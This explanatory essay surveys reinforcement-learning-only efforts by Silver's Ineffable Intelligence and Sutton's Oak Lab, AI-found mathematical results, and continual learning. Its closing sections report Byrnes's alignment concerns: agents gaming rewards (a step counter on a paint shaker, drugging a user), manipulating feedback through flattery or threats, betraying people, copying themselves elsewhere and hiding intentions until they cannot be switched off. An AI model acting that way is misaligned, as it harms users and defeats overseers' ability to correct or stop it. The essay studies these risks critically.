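Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay. Its June 2026 announcement with Google Cloud, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, describes a "superlearner" that will acquire knowledge and skills "without relying on human data", from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces an investment by the venture firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin also rule out pretraining. This is RL alone in one of the two stricter senses, depending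 on whether the designers will shape the rewards or arrange a curriculum. The company has published little about its methods.

Ineffable expects the superlearner to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then surpass them. Language is the oddest of these, since agents without human speakers around would have no reason to develop English.

People might then struggle to learn what the agents had found. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on AI and science, describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters. Kim selected concepts that were new to people, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and showed the grandmasters positions from games where AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters became better at solving chess problems, and their comments suggested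 they partly understood the concepts. Kim acknowledges that chess problems have no obvious counterpart in science, where researchers also need to explain a method to their colleagues.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round in European history. Much of its early work concerns computing. NVIDIA, which is helping to design the system, explains that pretraining runs a fixed dataset through a model, whereas RL creates its data as it goes. The system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop, which puts heavy demands on memory and the connections between chips. NVIDIA describes the aim as models that learn "through simulation and experience".

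Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents in the era of simulation never crossed the gap between closed problems with one exact reward and the open-ended problems of the real world. New agents that learn in simulation face the same gap, and faster chips do not close it, because they only let an agent practise more inside the simulator.

Some of Ineffable's team have faced this difficulty before. Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the six "cofounders" who joined Ineffable in September 2026 did not found it. Three of them, Junhyuk Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. All four co-wrote the paper in which AlphaStar, when trained without human games, rated below StarCraft II's easiest built-in opponent. Oh led AlphaStar's reinforcement learning and now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

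As of December 2026, Ineffable appears to have published no technical results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team has found a way around the 2019 failure or expects a larger budget to be enough.

### Oak Lab and a world too big to simulate

Sutton and Javed came to Oak Lab from Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, Carmack (2025) marvels that a language model can "know everything without learning anything". He compares pretraining to throwing everything in a blender, whereas people and animals learn from a stream of events they take part in.

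The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton as calling today's deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan in real time on only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single high-end AI processor uses around fifty times as much. Oak Lab, too, appears to have published no results so far.

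In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the founders explain their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly larger than any agent in it, so an agent cannot store the right response to every situation in advance. It has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. For example, a courier who memorised a city's streets last year still has to learn about this week's roadworks.

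The hypothesis also counts against simulators, because a simulator runs on computers that are a tiny part of the world and so has to leave out nearly everything. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Simulators are central to Silver's plan, so Sutton, his former co-author, is betting against him on this point.

Each approach faces a serious problem. Ataraxos, the Stratego agent, learned from about 2.1 × 10¹¹ steps of play in a week. A robot making ten decisions a second in the real world would need about 665 years to collect that many. Oak Lab therefore has to invent algorithms that learn from far less experience than any of the war-game agents did, while Ineffable has to build simulators where what agents learn also works outside the simulation. The war games support Silver's position where people can write down the rules exactly, but Sutton's objection applies to almost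 everything else, including real wars.

An agent could also build its own simulator. Both the 2025 essay and Oak Lab's plans include a learned world model, which the agent would use for practice and correct when its predictions were wrong. MuZero already did this for board games, but it needed millions of games in an exact simulator to learn such a small world.

### Can a system built on human data discover anything new?

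Silver says in NVIDIA's announcement that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of AI, building systems that know what people already know. He thinks the harder problem, building systems that discover new knowledge, "requires a very different approach". The 2025 essay is blunter about language models trained with human feedback and human reasoning: "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

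Mathematics offers a clean test, because a proof is either valid or not and mathematicians know which questions are open. One open question, the invariant subspace problem, concerns linear operators, which are rules that move every point of a space while preserving addition and scaling. If an operator stretches a flat sheet sideways, the horizontal line through the centre maps onto itself. In a complex space of any finite dimension above one, every linear operator maps some smaller subspace into itself. For decades nobody knew whether the same was true of every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics.

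*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a negative answer to the problem on December 2, 2026, in a five-page paper signed by its language model Claude. The paper constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

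72news.ru reports another case from mid-November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner describes internal OpenAI models that solved several decades-old problems in a few hours each.

No human text contained these results, so the claim that a system built on human data cannot discover anything new is false. The results do not refute the essay's weaker claim that imitating people "in isolation" is unlikely to lead to superhuman ability across many important subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models with RL after pretraining, and the models also reason at length before they answer. Neither company has published a comparison showing how much each stage contributes to a discovery like this one. The mathematics results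 are evidence for combining human data with RL, much as AlphaStar was in StarCraft II.

The same results count against Sutton's version of the argument. The Decoder reports that he considers generative AI good at imitation but unable to evaluate what it produces, and therefore incapable of real discovery. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that without a goal "there's no right thing to say". That is true of pretraining by itself, but a model rewarded for correct proofs has a goal, and a proof checker can verify whether it has succeeded.

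Silver has a better reply, based on a thought experiment in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He argues that a language model released in a society that believed the Earth was flat would retain that error without contact with the world, however much it improved its own code. Mathematics does not test this argument, because a mathematician can settle a question by reasoning from axioms already in the textbooks, while correcting a false belief about nature may require an observation that nobody has made.

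Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, supports this reply in *LLMs can't jump*. He divides discovery into finding patterns in data, deducing consequences, and inventing a new hypothesis for the deductions to start from. He argues that language models have mastered finding patterns and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing hypotheses. His test case is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little data. The counterexample of December 2026 shows that a model can invent a mathematical object that people had failed to find. The line between deduction and invention therefore looks less sharp than Zahavy's argument requires, although the counterexample is not a new theory of nature.

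Silver's flat-Earth example doesn't show that an AI must discard human knowledge before learning from experience. Writers in such a society would probably have recorded that ships disappear over the horizon hull first and that the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon. A model that reasoned well could infer from these reports that a round Earth was more likely. If the records were inconclusive, the model would need new observations, but it could make them with the same instruments as Silver's agents and still draw on the records, just as human scientists read earlier work before they experiment.

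To justify starting from nothing, Silver must also show that human knowledge does lasting harm, for example by keeping a system from ideas that people would find absurd. There is a little evidence that it does. AlphaGo Zero beat a program that had started from human games, although the match did not isolate the effect of those games. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining limits what a language model will try. In WIRED, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided "an amazing shortcut", and learning from experience to a renewable fuel. The comparison does not explain why a company shouldn't start with human data and then learn from experience.

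### Learning rules discovered by machine

The best recent news for Silver's side is that Oh and colleagues had a machine find a reinforcement learning rule, as they report in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). People designed all the rules described so far, from REINFORCE to PPO and GRPO.

Their method has two levels. At the lower level, a population of agents plays many different games, and a shared rule determines how each agent updates its policy and predictions. At the upper level, training adjusts that rule so that agents using it collect more reward. The system therefore learns the update from the whole population's experience, instead of a person setting it to, say, the step size times the return times a slope.

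The discovered rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading RL algorithms on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery. The second result matters more, because a rule that worked only on the games that produced it would be of little use for building a general agent. These results are impressive, but a little narrower than the claim in *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, an essay about the work, that the rule is better than all the RL algorithms people have created.

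Kahn suggests that by hiring Oh, Ineffable has signalled that it will use this kind of automated research. If each discovered rule helps to find the next, the company could improve its algorithms faster than people can invent them. But the method needs environments with clear scores at both levels, so it does not help where nobody can say what the reward should be. Other companies could also use such rules on pretrained language models.

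### Learning without forgetting

An agent that learns throughout its life has to keep what it learned earlier. Neural networks are bad at this because the same parameters store many lessons, and each new update can damage old ones.

A network with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Suppose it multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. With a and b both at 0.5, it has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 1. It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 0. Its output starts at 0.5, so training lowers a to 0, while b stays the same because the second input is zero. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for (1, 1) has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Alternating between the two examples would have led to a = 0 and b = 1, which gets both right.

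OpenAI Five and AlphaStar dealt with this by playing against past opponents as well as current ones. An agent with a single stream of real experience cannot return to last year's circumstances. It can store recordings and rehearse them, but the archive grows every day, and some of it will no longer be true.

Sutton and Javed call forgetting "totally curable". They may be right, but Oak Lab has yet to publish an agent that demonstrates this. Researchers outside their camp also think the problem is important. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before founding his own company, considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces. A solution would therefore also help language models, and their developers could add it to systems that already know a great deal.

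### An agent with no human habits

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, raises the main safety objection to these plans in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be RL agents rather than language models but, unlike them, he thinks no one knows how to give such an agent acceptable aims.

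Byrnes thinks that if a language model seems kind, that is some real evidence that it is safe, because pretraining turns what the model observes directly into how it behaves. When people in the training text respond politely to a request, the model learns to do the same. An RL agent has no such mechanism. In Byrnes's example, an agent without social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream and learns that queuing leads to ice cream and bothers nobody. It will join the queue if it wants ice cream, but it learns nothing about whether it ought to queue. Most people feel some pull to follow the norm because, he argues, the brain's reward system makes fitting in feel good.

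An agent trained on reward alone would treat people's feelings as more facts about its surroundings. It would cooperate when doing so earned it reward. Byrnes thinks it would be "all-but-certain" to betray people when that earned more, unless someone invents a reward that makes it care about them.

This certainty is hard to justify when nobody has built such an agent. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent that lowered an expert's guard with signs of friendship and then attacked him, is a small example of an agent learning to exploit trust. But Diplomacy rewards betrayal by design, so the example doesn't show that an agent would do the same in a world where trust is usually beneficial. Byrnes also recognises that his contrast with language models may fade, because developers keep adding RL to them and he already sees more bad behaviour as a result.

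The second part of his argument concerns the gap between the reward and what the agent comes to want. An agent that plans ahead usually judges a plan by its value function, which has learned to predict reward in familiar situations. A clever new plan is unfamiliar, so the prediction may be wrong. Reward corrects the error only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself onto other computers. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because of what they have learned to value, even though the drug would give them intense reward. We approve of this in people, but it would alarm a programmer who relied on the reward to control an agent.

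### Adjustable rewards

Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to calculate the agent's reward. The network takes as input the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and bases the reward on measurable signals. The agent learns to maximise this reward, while user feedback gradually corrects the network, so the reward can change over time. Under their proposal, if a factory agent began to cover the planet with paperclips, people would show distress and the reward would change before the agent did much damage.

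A made-up fitness assistant shows how this might work. Its reward is a × steps (in thousands) + b × hours of sleep, and both weights start at 1. A hard routine with 15,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 20, and a gentler one with 9,000 steps and 8 hours scores 17, so the agent recommends the hard one. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system raises b to 3. The hard routine now scores 30 and the gentler one 33, so the agent recommends the gentler one.

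Byrnes replies that the agent can do better than either routine by cheating. In one of his examples, it attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the shaker registers 200,000 steps a day and the user still sleeps 5 hours, the score is 215. To make this less attractive than the gentle routine, the system would have to cut a, the weight on steps, below about 0.05. A real walk of 10,000 steps would then be worth less than ten minutes' sleep, and with so much weight on sleep, the agent could gain by drugging the user. Byrnes compares the range of possible rewards to a snake pit, where a sophisticated way of choosing doesn't help if every option is dangerous.

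A neural network can represent much more than two weights can, so it might learn to recognise the paint shaker and penalise it. But the correction depends on the user's feedback, and an agent that can influence the user can influence that feedback. It might flatter, deceive or threaten people into reporting that they are happy. Byrnes admits he is guessing at the details of a vague proposal.

He argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the problem is worse for RL agents than for language models because programmers write rewards in code, not in ordinary language. A developer could have a language model score the agent's behaviour against a plain description of the goal. That might catch crude tricks such as the paint shaker, but the agent would have an incentive to find behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly. Using a language model would also bring human text back into a system meant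 to do without it.

Engineers already fix bad rewards by trial and error. When an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by spinning in circles, they could stop it, change the reward and train it again. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers will have to solve this kind of cheating anyway if they want very capable agents. Byrnes expects the usual fixes to keep working for some time and to produce increasingly impressive and profitable systems. He expects them to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the fix and hide its intentions until nobody can switch it off. Shorter-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour, would make such plans less attractive, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

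Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, might be harder to understand, and would not be guaranteed to align perfectly. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists. He hopes to learn from whatever makes people care about one another, though nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works.

In their essay, Silver and Sutton also describe the time that physical experience takes as a source of safety. A new drug still needs lengthy trials, for example, and they think such delays may slow an AI's improvement of itself. This would apply to Oak Lab's agents, which are meant to learn in real time, but much less to Ineffable's, because a simulator removes the delay.
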